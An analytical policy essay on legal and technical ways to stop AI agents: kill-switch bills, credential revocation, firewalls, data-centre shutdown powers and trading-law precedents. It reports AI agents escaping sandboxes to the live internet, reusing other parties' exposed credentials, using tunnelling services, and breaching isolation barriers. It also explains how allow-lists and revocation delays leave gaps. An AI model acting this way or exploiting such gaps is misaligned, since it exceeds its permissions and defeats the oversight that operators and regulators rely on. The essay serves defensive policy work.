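Even a different model can continue the harm if the fault lies in the agent's instructions or scaffold. NEPIC advises businesses to plan for switching to another AI provider, and Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio recommends in ITPro that they look for alternative models. That is sound advice for a retailer whose usual model has gone offline, but if an employee has mistakenly told the purchasing agent to keep 3,000 kettles in stock instead of 300, the replacement model will go on ordering too many.

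### Copies beyond the developer's reach

Everything so far assumes that the developer, or a company it pays, runs the model. But other people may have copies, and the developer's own servers may be abroad. In the table below, a "domestic order" is one a government gives under its own law.

| Where the model runs | What a domestic order can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| On strangers' machines, from published weights | End the developer's own service and further downloads from domestic sites; make domestic cloud companies stop hosting the model | Recall copies people have already downloaded |
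| On a thief's machines, from stolen weights | Make domestic cloud companies shut down any copy they find | Make the thief obey, or find a copy on private or foreign machines |
| On a domestic company's servers abroad | Make the company stop them remotely | Guarantee the result if another government or a local partner controls the site |
| On a foreign company's servers abroad | Close the company's domestic sites; perhaps block domestic users | Stop the model, or prevent its use against domestic targets |

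People who object to kill switches usually point to published weights. Andrellos Mitchell, a lawyer quoted by TechRound, argues that a switch assumes a central point of control, whereas people copy model weights, modify them and pass them on. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point tells ITPro that AI runs on phones and laptops as well as in data centres, and that you would have to find all of it before shutting it down.

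They are right about small models. The largest models, however, need many expensive chips, which few people own, and NEPIC says that third-party data centres currently host nearly all AI systems. An order to the big cloud companies could therefore stop much of the use of a large published model, though a determined user could still run it abroad. No later order can retrieve published weights, so a government that considers a model too dangerous for strangers to run has to act before the developer publishes it.

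When a customer runs a model on its own premises with the developer's permission, the developer can stop that copy remotely only if it has access to the customer's machines and the customer has not disabled that access. A shutdown law would be more reliable if it also required the customer to be able to stop the model.

A thief may make only one copy of a model's weights, but nobody with a duty to shut that copy down knows where it is. Cloud companies can give only limited help, because they can more easily see how much computing a customer uses than which model the customer is running. An agent that copied its own model's weights to an outside server would create the same problem. This is a good reason for the AI Kill Switch Act to treat unauthorised access to the weights as a loss of control, even if nothing has yet gone wrong.

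When servers are abroad, who controls them matters most. The June directive cut off customers in Britain because it bound the American company that ran the models. NEPIC points out that hosting the models in Britain would not have protected those customers, since a developer can shut down its service in a British data centre from elsewhere. Orders in the opposite direction are weaker. The EU's AI Act lets authorities order the withdrawal of a high-risk system in some circumstances, but NEPIC doubts that anyone knows how this would work for a system hosted outside the EU.

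A shutdown order comes closest to reaching every machine running a model when the US government gives it to an American developer that has kept the model's weights secret and secure. Once other people have the weights, the order no longer reaches every machine. Most other governments can reach all the machines running an American model only if the developer cooperates or the US government helps.

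### Britain's proposed power over data centres

Britain has export controls too, but they restrict sending technology abroad and would not directly stop a British company from using it at home. In 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel tried to fill this gap with an amendment to a cybersecurity bill then before Parliament. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would allow regulations that let the secretary of state order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system it uses or deploys. A campaign group worked with Sobel on the proposal, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, and 11 other MPs from several parties sponsored it.

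The secretary of state would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- someone or something has compromised the security or operation of network and information systems that the bill protects;
- an AI system used or deployed by a data centre caused this or contributed to it;
- the compromise poses a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

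The minister would have to report the order and the reasons for it to Parliament within seven days.

The amendment also contains a capability duty. Regulations would have to require data-centre operators to install the equipment needed to comply, provide a secure channel for the minister's instructions and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, an operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. Breaking these requirements would be a crime, and the government could close premises or turn off systems itself if it reasonably believed that an operator was breaking them or about to. The operator could then ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation.

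The exercises are the most useful part, because a drill can reveal a forgotten generator or an automatic restart before there is an emergency. But the duties fall on data centre operators, who may be able to comply only by shutting down the whole data centre if they can't see which program is the AI system. The amendment doesn't mention failover, and its conditions for reopening apply to the data centre, so the AI system could resume at another site the same afternoon.

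The power might also not cover an unreleased model that escaped from a test, like the one OpenAI was testing in July, even if it was running in London. Under the definitions, an AI system counts as "used or deployed" only if it is available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to providers of essential services.

The shutdown power may also depend on a data centre's size. The bill would regulate data centres with computing equipment rated at 1 megawatt or more, or 10 megawatts or more if they serve only their owner, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. The amendment borrows the bill's definition of a data centre but leaves unclear whether these thresholds would also limit the shutdown power. If they did, a company could run several hundred of the most powerful servers, at roughly 10 to 15 kilowatts each, in its own building without being subject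 to an order.

The House of Commons debated the amendment on 16 June (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). Sobel said that having data centres in Britain allows the government to regulate them. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, cited the competition regulator's estimate that Amazon and Microsoft have 70 to 80 percent of the public cloud market. An order to those two companies would therefore reach most of the rented servers in the country. But both companies are American and have data centres abroad that could take over the work.

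In September Lord Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the House of Lords. He stressed that ministers would use it only as a last resort, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The government rejected the idea, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". Its main reason, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), was that blocking dangerous models in Britain would do little if they were still available or being built elsewhere. El Balad's *لندن ترفض مقترحاً لمنح الدولة صلاحية إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي عند الطوارئ* adds that a government spokesperson said technology companies were responsible for safe development.

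The government's reason is a good argument against relying on a domestic power alone, but a weaker one against having such a power at all. An emergency order is meant to end a particular danger. If an agent attacking a British power company runs only on British servers, shutting them down would help even though other models remain available abroad. The objection is much stronger for an attack run from foreign servers. Britain would then have to block the agent's connections or persuade its developer to stop it.

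Ministers might achieve part of this through Clause 43 of the bill, which allows the government to give directions to regulated companies for national security. In February the Liberal Democrat MP David Chadwick moved an amendment to add a requirement to remove or disable hardware and software, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026). His amendment suggests that the clause did not then clearly cover such orders.

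On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. When MPs debated the bill in late November, it included a clause on gathering information about incidents in which people lose oversight or control of an AI agent. Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, and the minister said he might have to write to her, Miller reports in *Cyber security*.

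Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes an October clause that would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. This is hard to reconcile with the reason the government gave in September for rejecting a shutdown power. If Parliament can require a foreign developer to submit to inspection, it can also require the developer to stop serving a model to British users, or to stop an agent that is attacking a British hospital. Either requirement would be difficult to enforce unless the developer had customers, staff or assets in Britain that it did not want to lose.

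## Cutting off tools, credentials and network connections

When an agent runs on servers that a government can't reach, the people it affects can still limit what it does. They can withdraw a tool, revoke a credential or isolate the agent from the network. Suppose the kitchenware retailer wants its purchasing agent to stop ordering kettles. If the retailer withdraws the ordering tool, the scaffold sends no more orders, but the supplier would still accept the agent's key. If the supplier revokes the key, the scaffold can keep sending orders, but the supplier rejects them. If the cloud company isolates the server, the orders never arrive, but the key still works from any other computer.

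Cutting off an agent's tools, credentials or network connections is also useful when someone could stop the computation, because it can block some of the agent's actions without blocking them all. For example, an agent that has lost access to the bank can still write a report on kettle sales.

### Withdrawing a tool

The retailer has to withdraw the ordering tool in two places. It has to delete the tool from the list sent to the model with each request, so that the model no longer receives a description of it. But the text the model receives still contains the morning's earlier orders, and the model may copy their format and output another. The scaffold may carry out that order if it still contains the program that places orders, so the retailer also has to make the scaffold reject it.

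The developer can stop returning structured tool requests to one customer or to all customers, and it can switch off tools that run on its own servers. It can't remove the retailer's ordering program. A retailer determined to carry on could have the model write its orders as ordinary sentences and have the scaffold pick out the product and quantity. This workaround takes deliberate effort, so cutting off tool requests works well when an honest business's agent has gone wrong, but less well against a customer using an agent for fraud.

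The supplier can withdraw the tool by closing its interface for software that places orders. This stops every customer's agent, as well as older ordering programs that do not use AI.

All these measures are weak if the agent keeps a general-purpose tool, such as a browser or a code runner, that can replace many others. In a September training task, an OpenAI agent used code to query other search engines directly after its search tool returned irrelevant results, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Those requests failed at first, but the attempt shows why a list of forbidden tools is a poor way to write a stop order. If the retailer removes the ordering tool but leaves a code runner and a readable copy of the supplier's key, the agent can write its own ordering program.

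### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI defined its own pause that month in terms of tool use. An agent in a training run had got past restrictions meant to keep it off the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run, then decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. IANS reports that the pause was to last until OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming.

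OpenAI had made a similar distinction in July. Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, it paused inference in its research clusters for runs with abilities such as executing code.

This is a sensible way to limit a stop, because a model can't break into anything without tools. But the September wording would be ambiguous in a law, because "with tool-use" might limit all three activities or only inference. Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026) describes a pause in training with tools, while Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports a pause in training without that limit.

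Exame also notes that OpenAI didn't say whether the pause covered only tools with internet access or a wider range. The difference matters because the agent in the September run was supposed to be searching a stored, offline copy of the web, so a pause limited to tools with internet access would have let an identical run continue. A stop order should therefore define a tool by what it can do if its restrictions fail.

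OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it had also resumed "internal inference", which suggests that customers' agents had kept running during the pause. An 11-day pause would have begun on 20 September, the date of the incident. OpenAI announced the wider pause five days later, so that part may have been shorter.

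OpenAI could carry out this pause alone because it owned the models, ran the agents and controlled the environment they worked in. No single company does all three for the retailer's agent.

### Keys, access tokens and renewal tokens

A key is a long string of characters that usually works until someone cancels it. An access token works for a set period, after which the scaffold must get another by presenting a refresh token to the server that issues access tokens. The refresh token may last for weeks, but the supplier's ordering system won't accept it in place of an access token.

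Suppose that at 9:00 the scaffold receives an access token that is valid for 60 minutes. Each time an order arrives, the ordering system checks that the token is genuine and hasn't expired, but it doesn't check with the issuing server whether access has been revoked. At 9:10 an employee sees that the agent is buying far too many kettles and revokes the renewal token. The agent can't get another access token, but the one it already has will work until 10:00. If the agent places forty $9,000 orders an hour, it could place about 33 more, worth roughly $300,000, after the employee sees confirmation of the revocation.

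The delay equals the time left on the token at the moment of revocation. With a 60-minute token, it could be almost an hour. It would average half an hour if the scaffold fetched a new token only when the old one expired and the employee was equally likely to act at any moment.

The supplier can shorten the delay by issuing tokens with shorter lifetimes or by checking with the issuing server when an order arrives.

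| How the supplier checks | Longest use after revocation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, expiry only | 60 minutes | One renewal an hour for each agent |
| 5-minute token, expiry only | 5 minutes | Twelve renewals an hour; an outage of the issuing server soon stops every agent |
| Live check, with each answer reused for 60 seconds | 1 minute | Frequent messages to the issuing server, which must stay available |
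| Live check on every order | Only orders that have already passed the check | An extra message and a short delay for every order |

With 10,000 agents, shortening token lifetimes from 60 minutes to 5 would raise renewals from 10,000 to 120,000 an hour, or about 33 a second, which a large supplier could handle. Relying on one server for live checks is a bigger problem. If that server fails, the supplier must either reject every order, including a hospital's, or accept orders without knowing whether someone has revoked the token.

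The supplier could make a live check before accepting an order and rely on expiry when an agent only looks up stock. OAuth, the usual standard for such tokens, lets services choose between the two. A shutdown law could too, but it should base compliance on how long the service takes to start refusing the agent's requests. If an inspector checks only that the employee revoked the renewal token at 9:10, the supplier would pass even though the agent is still buying kettles.

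### Who can revoke a credential

The organisation that issues a credential can cancel it, and usually lets the account holder do so as well. The bank and the retailer can both cancel the payment key. The developer can cancel only the key it gave the retailer for sending requests to the model. It normally has no list of the retailer's other keys and no authority over them.

A credential is harder to revoke when an agent shares it. If the purchasing agent uses the same supplier key as the retailer's website, cancelling the key also stops the website from showing customers what is in stock. If the agent uses an employee's login, the bank can't distinguish the agent's payments from the employee's. Staff may hesitate to revoke a credential when they don't know what else will stop working. Giving each agent its own credentials takes little work when the retailer sets the agent up but is much harder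 during an incident.

The retailer can also keep all the agent's credentials in a separate program, often called a gateway. The scaffold sends each request to the gateway, which attaches the right key and passes the request on. The agent never receives a key it could copy, and the retailer can cut off every service by switching off the gateway. But the gateway is an attractive target for thieves, and it offers no protection if an employee pastes a key into the agent's instructions.

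### Why revocation matters after inference stops

Many programs can use a key without calling a model. The purchasing agent may have written a short script that checks the stock every night and orders whatever is low. If the developer stops inference, the script still runs with the supplier's key. A copy of the scaffold on another server may have the same key and use a different developer's model. Revoking the key stops both from placing orders, even if nobody knows they exist.

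Other people and agents may also have the key. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an OpenAI model reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left where anyone could read it, according to OpenAI. The token was for GitHub, a website where programmers store code. Revoking the token would have prevented this, but stopping the agent that left it would not have.

An agent may also use credentials that nobody gave it. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach identifies outside organisations whose publicly exposed credentials the agents used in the attack. In a separate case, Condon reports, OpenAI's agents found developer keys for US Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. Cancelling the credentials OpenAI had issued to its agents would not have disabled any of these.

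Only the owners of such credentials, or the services that issued them, can cancel them, and they may not know that an agent has used them. A shutdown mandate should therefore require a company that discovers such use to warn the owners and issuers immediately. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. Without a legal duty, a company could decide whom to tell and when.

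### Working out what belongs to the agent

To follow an order to cut off "the agent", each recipient must be able to tell which accounts and running programs belong to it. The developer knows the purchasing agent as a customer account, which the retailer may also use for an unrelated chatbot. The cloud company has a record of a rented server, the supplier has an access key, and the bank has a payment account. No common identifier links these records. If the agent has started three helpers under different accounts, even the retailer may not have a complete list.

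In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity ties each action by an AI system to a responsible human. Thick identity divides AI systems into separate, lasting agents, each with a coherent set of goals, so that the law can penalise the agent itself. They think the law needs both, because even a careful owner often can't predict or supervise everything an agent does.

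The paper's opening example is set in 2030. A homeowner lets an AI assistant improve his internet connection. It starts seventeen copies of itself and consults another company's model, while a group of small open-source agents examines nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because someone or something has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

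For an emergency stop, thin identity is the more urgent of the two. The retailer can cancel a key without knowing whether seventeen copies count as one agent or seventeen, as long as it knows they all use that key. A stop order requires a record of which programs share an owner, a task or a set of permissions. It doesn't require a theory of the programs' goals, though courts may want one later when they decide whom to penalise.

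*IDs for AI Systems*, a 2024 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, makes a more modest proposal. Each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, would have an identifier that people dealing with it could use to look up related information. One of the reasons given is that people may not know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. Arbel and colleagues cite the paper as an approach that could provide thin identity but not thick identity.

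*Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) proposes the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. Its founders would have to disclose its owners, and any change of ownership would go on the public record. It could own property and make contracts, so a court could seize its money or computing resources. The law would recognise an action as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate. A managing AI could give subordinate agents limited permissions under that certificate.

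This structure could make an emergency stop simpler, because if an authority cancelled the certificate, every subordinate agent would immediately lose the power to act for the company. But suppliers and banks would have to check for cancellation, which would cause the same delay as with the 60-minute token. An agent that had broken into a network would also have no reason to present its certificate. Arbel and colleagues expect people to hide their connection with agents that might make them liable, and note that starting a new copy of a model is far easier than stealing a person's identity.

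Arbel and colleagues cite an older objection from the law professor Lynn LoPucki, who wants to ban algorithms from running companies because he thinks the practice would mostly serve crime. They reply that A-corps would make both agents and their owners easier to hold to account. That may be true of companies that register, but if an agent has its own money and computing power, a shutdown would have to cut off more resources. A legislature that wants agents to be easier to stop can require identifiers and separate credentials without creating a new kind of company.

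Identifiers would work best if services refused important requests from agents without them. A bank could decline a payment request from any agent that can't prove who operates it. This would stop some unidentified agents without anyone having to find them first. The same rule would be harder to apply to a shop's public website, where an agent using a browser can look like an ordinary customer. Checking everyone would mean asking people to identify themselves before making ordinary purchases.

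The draft AI AGENT Act moves in this direction. According to a summary from Senator Warner's office (2026), it would create a Federal Trade Commission registry of trusted agents and require agents to make clear to outside websites that they have valid authorisation. The registry is meant to let the government act quickly against products that violate consumers' trust. But the draft would also guarantee agents secure access to certain large platforms, and Congress would need to ensure that this guarantee never prevents a platform from cutting off an agent that is doing damage.

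### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, have proposed a bill that deals with tools and credentials more directly than the AI Kill Switch Act does. Their Stop Rogue AI Act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards institute, to write standards and guidance on controlling AI agents. According to Congressman Gottheimer's office's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), these would help organisations to:

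- keep a continuous inventory of every agent on their systems;
- verify who built and who operates each one;
- monitor agents in real time for data theft, hostile instructions and behaviour outside approved limits;
- allow, deny or revoke an agent's access, actions and interactions at any time.

Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the standards should cover tamper-proof logs of what agents do. Such logs would help the retailer find the helpers its agent had started and the accounts it had opened. The inventory is just as important, because an employee can't revoke the access of an agent she doesn't know about. Lawler likewise argues in IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* that a pause "does not inventory the agents already on a hospital network".

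Gottheimer compares the bill to requiring licence plates on cars. The comparison fits the parts about inventory and verification, but not the power to revoke access, because a plate doesn't stop a car. That power would come from the controls each organisation installs. 李, in *Hugging Face安全事件成导火索，美国两党联手立法规范AI智能体*, reports that the standards would be binding on contractors bidding for new federal contracts but voluntary for most organisations, so most could choose not to install the controls.

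Gottheimer's office says he and Lawler introduced the bill on 9 September. A week later, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) still listed it among bills that lawmakers had announced but not formally introduced.

Even if Congress passed the bill unchanged, it would not create a stop order, but it could make one far easier to carry out. A regulator could refer to an agent's entry in the retailer's inventory instead of relying on a description that people might match to different agents.

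### Isolating an agent from the network

To isolate the purchasing agent, the cloud company or the retailer sets a firewall (a filter on network traffic) to block all connections to and from the agent's server. If incoming connections stayed open, a program elsewhere could still send the agent instructions. A complete block also ends the purchasing agent's loop, because its scaffold reaches the model over the network. An agent whose model runs on the same machine can keep working on the files it already has.

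Isolation preserves evidence that a shutdown might destroy, since the agent's memory and running programs stay in place. But blocking all network connections may also cut off the staff trying to control the server. They need to set up and test a separate management connection in advance, one that the agent can't use.

A firewall can block some of a server's connections from the first day. It can reject a list of forbidden destinations, but new websites appear constantly and nobody can list every bad one. A stricter firewall permits only listed destinations. The purchasing agent needs to reach the developer's model, the supplier and the bank, so the firewall can reject everything else. If a fault then leads the agent to try a second supplier, the firewall blocks the order.

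The main weakness of such a list is that permitted services can connect the agent to people and computers that aren't on it. The agent can still reach the rest of the web through the developer's web search, and it can use a permitted email service to send orders to anyone with an email address. According to OpenAI, the model in the UK test used a public tunnelling service, which relays traffic between computers that might not otherwise be able to connect. Allowing one such service can give an agent access to thousands of destinations.

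Isolation can also fail because of errors in the barrier itself. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline environments for training and evaluation, with several layers of isolation. Before resuming training, the company set teams of agents to try to break out. According to The Tribune, the agents found unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. They also found ways to communicate across barriers meant to keep them apart. OpenAI says it repaired the weaknesses and found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors.

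Those results come from the company that built the barriers, and they involve models with unusually strong hacking skills. A retailer's purchasing agent is far less likely to try to break out, but the retailer's firewall has probably been tested far less. Isolation should therefore accompany revocation wherever possible. Once a supplier has cancelled the agent's key, it will reject the agent's orders even if the agent gets through the firewall.

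Where an agent runs also determines who can isolate it. Suppose a hospital runs a scheduling agent on a computer in its basement. Neither the model's developer nor a cloud company can block that computer's traffic. The hospital's internet provider could disconnect the building, but the agent would still have access to patient records and appointment systems on the hospital's internal network. Disconnecting the building might also cut doctors off from laboratories elsewhere. Only the hospital can isolate just the agent's computer, and only if it has divided its internal network to allow this.

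### Shutting down wider networks

If nobody can find the agent's computer, a government might consider cutting off a whole region or country. One existing US law that could be relevant is section 606 of title 47 of the U.S. Code, which comes from the Communications Act of 1934. It lets the president close wire communication facilities after proclaiming a state or threat of war involving the United States. For radio stations, proclaiming a public peril, disaster or other national emergency can be enough. The government must compensate the owners.

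Congress wrote the text decades before the internet existed, so how far this power extends to the internet is uncertain. An internet provider's cables seem to count as wire communication, but the owner of a private data centre could argue that it operates no wire communication facility. The power also requires war or a threat of war. A foreign government's AI-assisted attack might meet that requirement, but a purchasing agent that had copied itself around the country and was running up debts would not. The radio provision might still let the president close mobile-phone masts if the agent's damage amounted to a national emergency.

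The power also applies only within US jurisdiction. In a 2025 assessment for the research organisation RAND, Michael Vermeer considered a global internet shutdown as one of three last resorts against a rogue AI that had spread around the world. The others were electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions and specialised AI programs that would fight the rogue one. He concluded that the existing technical tools might not be effective and called for more research and planning.

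Shutting down the whole internet would be very difficult because it has no central switch. It consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks that exchange messages about which addresses they can reach. A network's operator or the operators of neighbouring networks can disconnect it by no longer passing on those messages. Disconnecting every network would require operators in many countries to act at nearly the same time, and some governments would refuse. Operators could also disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, but programs that already had the addresses could still connect.

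Even a successful internet shutdown would leave the agent running wherever it had a model, electricity and enough hardware. It might still act on a factory's or a power company's internal network. Engineers would lose their usual ways of finding copies of the agent and sharing fixes, and card payments and many hospital systems would fail. Any copy that nobody had found would be back online once the connections were restored.

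Disconnecting particular data centres or blocks of IP addresses after investigators have traced an attack to them is more realistic than shutting down public networks. Internet providers and cloud companies could prepare for such targeted disconnections without giving a regulator power over everyone's communications. Emergency law should govern any general shutdown of public networks, with its own limits and oversight. An AI company's duty to be able to stop its agents should not depend on one.

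### Developers, deployers and tool providers

A duty on developers alone is sometimes enough. A developer that sells a finished agent, runs it on its own servers and supplies all its tools can stop the model, the scaffold and the tools together. It may also hold the agent's credentials. In that case, giving the customer duties over the same controls would add little.

The retailer built its own agent, so a duty on the developer would not cover much of it. Suppose the developer notices the purchasing agent behaving strangely, blocks the retailer's account and sends an email. If nobody at the retailer reads the email until Tuesday, a script with the supplier's key can order kettles all night, even though the developer has done everything it can. To stop the script, the law would need to require the retailer to have someone available who can cancel the key.

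Existing law doesn't clearly assign this job. Srinivasan (2026) observes that the EU's AI Act divides duties between a system's provider and its deployer, which leaves gaps when an agent behaves in ways its designers didn't anticipate. In California, AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This gives the retailer a reason to control its agent. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and the threat of one doesn't help a bank employee work out which key to cancel at 9:10.

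Tool providers are the hardest group to regulate. A supplier may receive thousands of orders a day without knowing which come from agents, let alone which agents are faulty. A duty to detect every faulty agent would be expensive and would encourage suppliers to reject unusual but legitimate orders. A more reasonable duty would require suppliers to stop accepting a credential soon after its owner or a regulator asks. Services that move large sums or control dangerous equipment could face shorter deadlines.

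| Party | Duty before an emergency | Duty when a stop is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Be able to switch off tool use for one account or all of them | Switch it off, cancel the credentials it issued and warn the deployer |
| Deployer | List its agents and their credentials, and give each agent its own | Disable the tools, cancel the credentials and warn other affected services |
| Cloud company | Be able to isolate one customer's server without disconnecting others | Block the server's traffic and preserve its contents |
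| Tool provider | Be able to revoke a credential within a set time | Reject further requests and confirm when the last successful one occurred |

The usual objection to extending duties this far is the burden on small businesses, and it is a serious one. A bakery that uses an agent to answer emails shouldn't need an emergency response team. The AI Kill Switch Act's thresholds for computing cost and revenue don't help in deciding what to ask of a deployer, because they measure the developer. It would be better to base a deployer's duties on what its agent can do. A bakery whose agent can only read public web pages might only have to know how to turn it off. If an agent can pay suppliers without approval or change the settings of a water plant, its deployer should have to keep a list of its credentials and practise cancelling them.

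Tech Policy Press argues that no company can secure AI agents alone, because the internet connects systems that many organisations run independently. This is a reason for a shutdown law to make each organisation responsible for cutting off the access it controls, and to put someone in charge of coordinating them. Suppose an agent is ordering kettles for a retailer. If the bank cancels the agent's payment key while the supplier still accepts its orders, the retailer will have kettles on the way that it can't pay for. A stop order should name every recipient the regulator can identify and specify which must act first.

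## What an agent leaves running, and how to reach a safe state

Even if the bank and the supplier cancel the purchasing agent's keys in the right order, kettles already on a lorry will still arrive. A mandate limited to computation has the same problem, because it works only if every action needs inference and nothing the agent left behind acts on its own.

Stopping inference prevents an agent from making new choices, but it may not stop processes that its earlier choices started. Suppose the agent outputs a file of 400 payments at the end of the month and the scaffold uploads it to the bank. The bank's software processes the file without calling the model. If the developer stops inference after the first payment, the other 399 still go out.

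Whether anything an agent leaves behind can act on its own depends on what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that can only read public web pages and draft reports leaves almost nothing behind, so stopping its computation is enough. That may not be enough if the agent can create something on another computer, such as a scheduled job or an account. This is another reason to base legal duties on an agent's permissions.

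### Three kinds of residual effect

Residual effects include unfinished transactions, standing instructions, and anything else the agent leaves behind, such as software or changed settings. Someone may be able to cancel an effect before it happens, or reverse it afterwards by restoring the earlier position. If neither is possible, people can only repair the damage.

An unfinished transaction is easy to cancel at first but gets harder with time. The supplier can cancel an order for 300 kettles until the lorry leaves. After that, the retailer has to send the kettles back and may have to pay for the return. Once the $9,000 payment has reached the supplier's account, the retailer needs a refund, which the supplier may refuse because it delivered exactly what the agent ordered. Some actions can't be reversed. If the agent has emailed the retailer's customer list to a stranger, the retailer can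 only warn its customers.

Delaying an agent's actions gives people more time to cancel them. For example, a bank could hold for one hour any large payment that an agent makes without human approval. This would delay legitimate payments too, so it makes sense only for sums big enough to justify the wait. A-Team Insight also recommends that companies be able to freeze task queues. Freezing a queue is better than deleting it because staff can read the waiting messages and release the harmless ones.

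Standing instructions include scheduled jobs, open orders and tasks the agent has given to other agents. They are usually easy to cancel once someone finds them, but they may be spread across several companies' computers. Delegated tasks can be especially hard to find. If the purchasing agent asked a freight company's agent to book a lorry, and that agent asked a warehouse's agent to reserve space, the retailer may never have heard of the warehouse. Each company would have to pass the cancellation on to the next.

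Expiry dates limit the damage from instructions that nobody finds. If the supplier accepts repeat orders from agents for only four weeks at a time, a forgotten order can produce at most four more deliveries, worth $36,000. Useful jobs would also lapse if nobody renewed them, including the nightly copying of the retailer's records. Someone at the retailer, not just the agent, would need a reminder before each expiry date.

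Software, accounts and changed settings remain until someone removes or restores them. The retailer can delete a script or close an account if it knows about them, but it can restore a setting only if it has a record of the old one. Restoring the setting may not undo the harm. If the agent opened a gap in the retailer's firewall for a week, closing it won't retrieve anything a thief copied that week. Software can also spread to systems the retailer doesn't control, as when other people's systems ran a malicious package that an Anthropic model had published.

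### Old software at Knight Capital

Software left behind can sit harmlessly for years and then start running. Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, stopped using a trading function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the code that stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was filled, and did not test the result. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settled order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened next. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

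In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market, but missed the eighth. The new software reused a signal that had once switched on Power Peg. When trading opened on 1 August, orders carrying that signal reached the eighth server and started Power Peg there. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight sent millions of orders and made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. It ultimately lost more than $460 million.

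Knight's loss shows how much damage software can do without any AI inference. Knight also had no plan for stopping the system, which kept trading while staff looked for the fault. They then removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which started Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC concluded that the staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

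Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. A company that uses agents should decide in advance which warnings justify a stop and who can order one before the cause is known.

### What trading law requires

Financial trading regulation is the closest legal precedent for a duty to control what software does, as well as whether it runs. The US market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to screen orders before they reach the market. Their controls must be reasonably designed to reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have the wrong price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must generally control these safeguards itself, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

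The retailer could apply the same idea to its purchasing agent by having its gateway reject orders once they total $20,000 in a day. This would limit the damage even if nobody noticed a fault. But the rule already applied to Knight in August 2012, and Knight's reviews had not considered whether its order-sending system might malfunction. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule, according to an SEC press release (2013). A legal duty to have controls is of little use if nobody tests them where orders leave the company.

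The US rule contains no duty to cancel orders already placed. In the EU, Article 12 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires an investment firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, at every trading venue it is connected to. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, trading desk or client responsible for each order. Without that information, it might have to cancel all its orders to remove those placed by one faulty program.

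ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm can use a combination of switches and procedures instead of a single physical button, as long as one decision can immediately withdraw all its orders or any subset of them. Such controls are practical enough that software companies sell them. CQG's *Emergency Controls*, a help page for a trading platform, describes how users can cancel orders by account, trader or algorithm, among other categories.

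EU law also requires others to be able to cancel orders when the firm that placed them can't or shouldn't do it. Article 21 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires a firm that lets clients trade through its own market access to be able to monitor their orders and automatically block or cancel certain ones. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires trading venues to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member asks because its own systems can't, or after the venue or a regulator has suspended trading. A shutdown law could likewise require the kettle supplier to cancel undispatched orders when the retailer has lost control of its agent.

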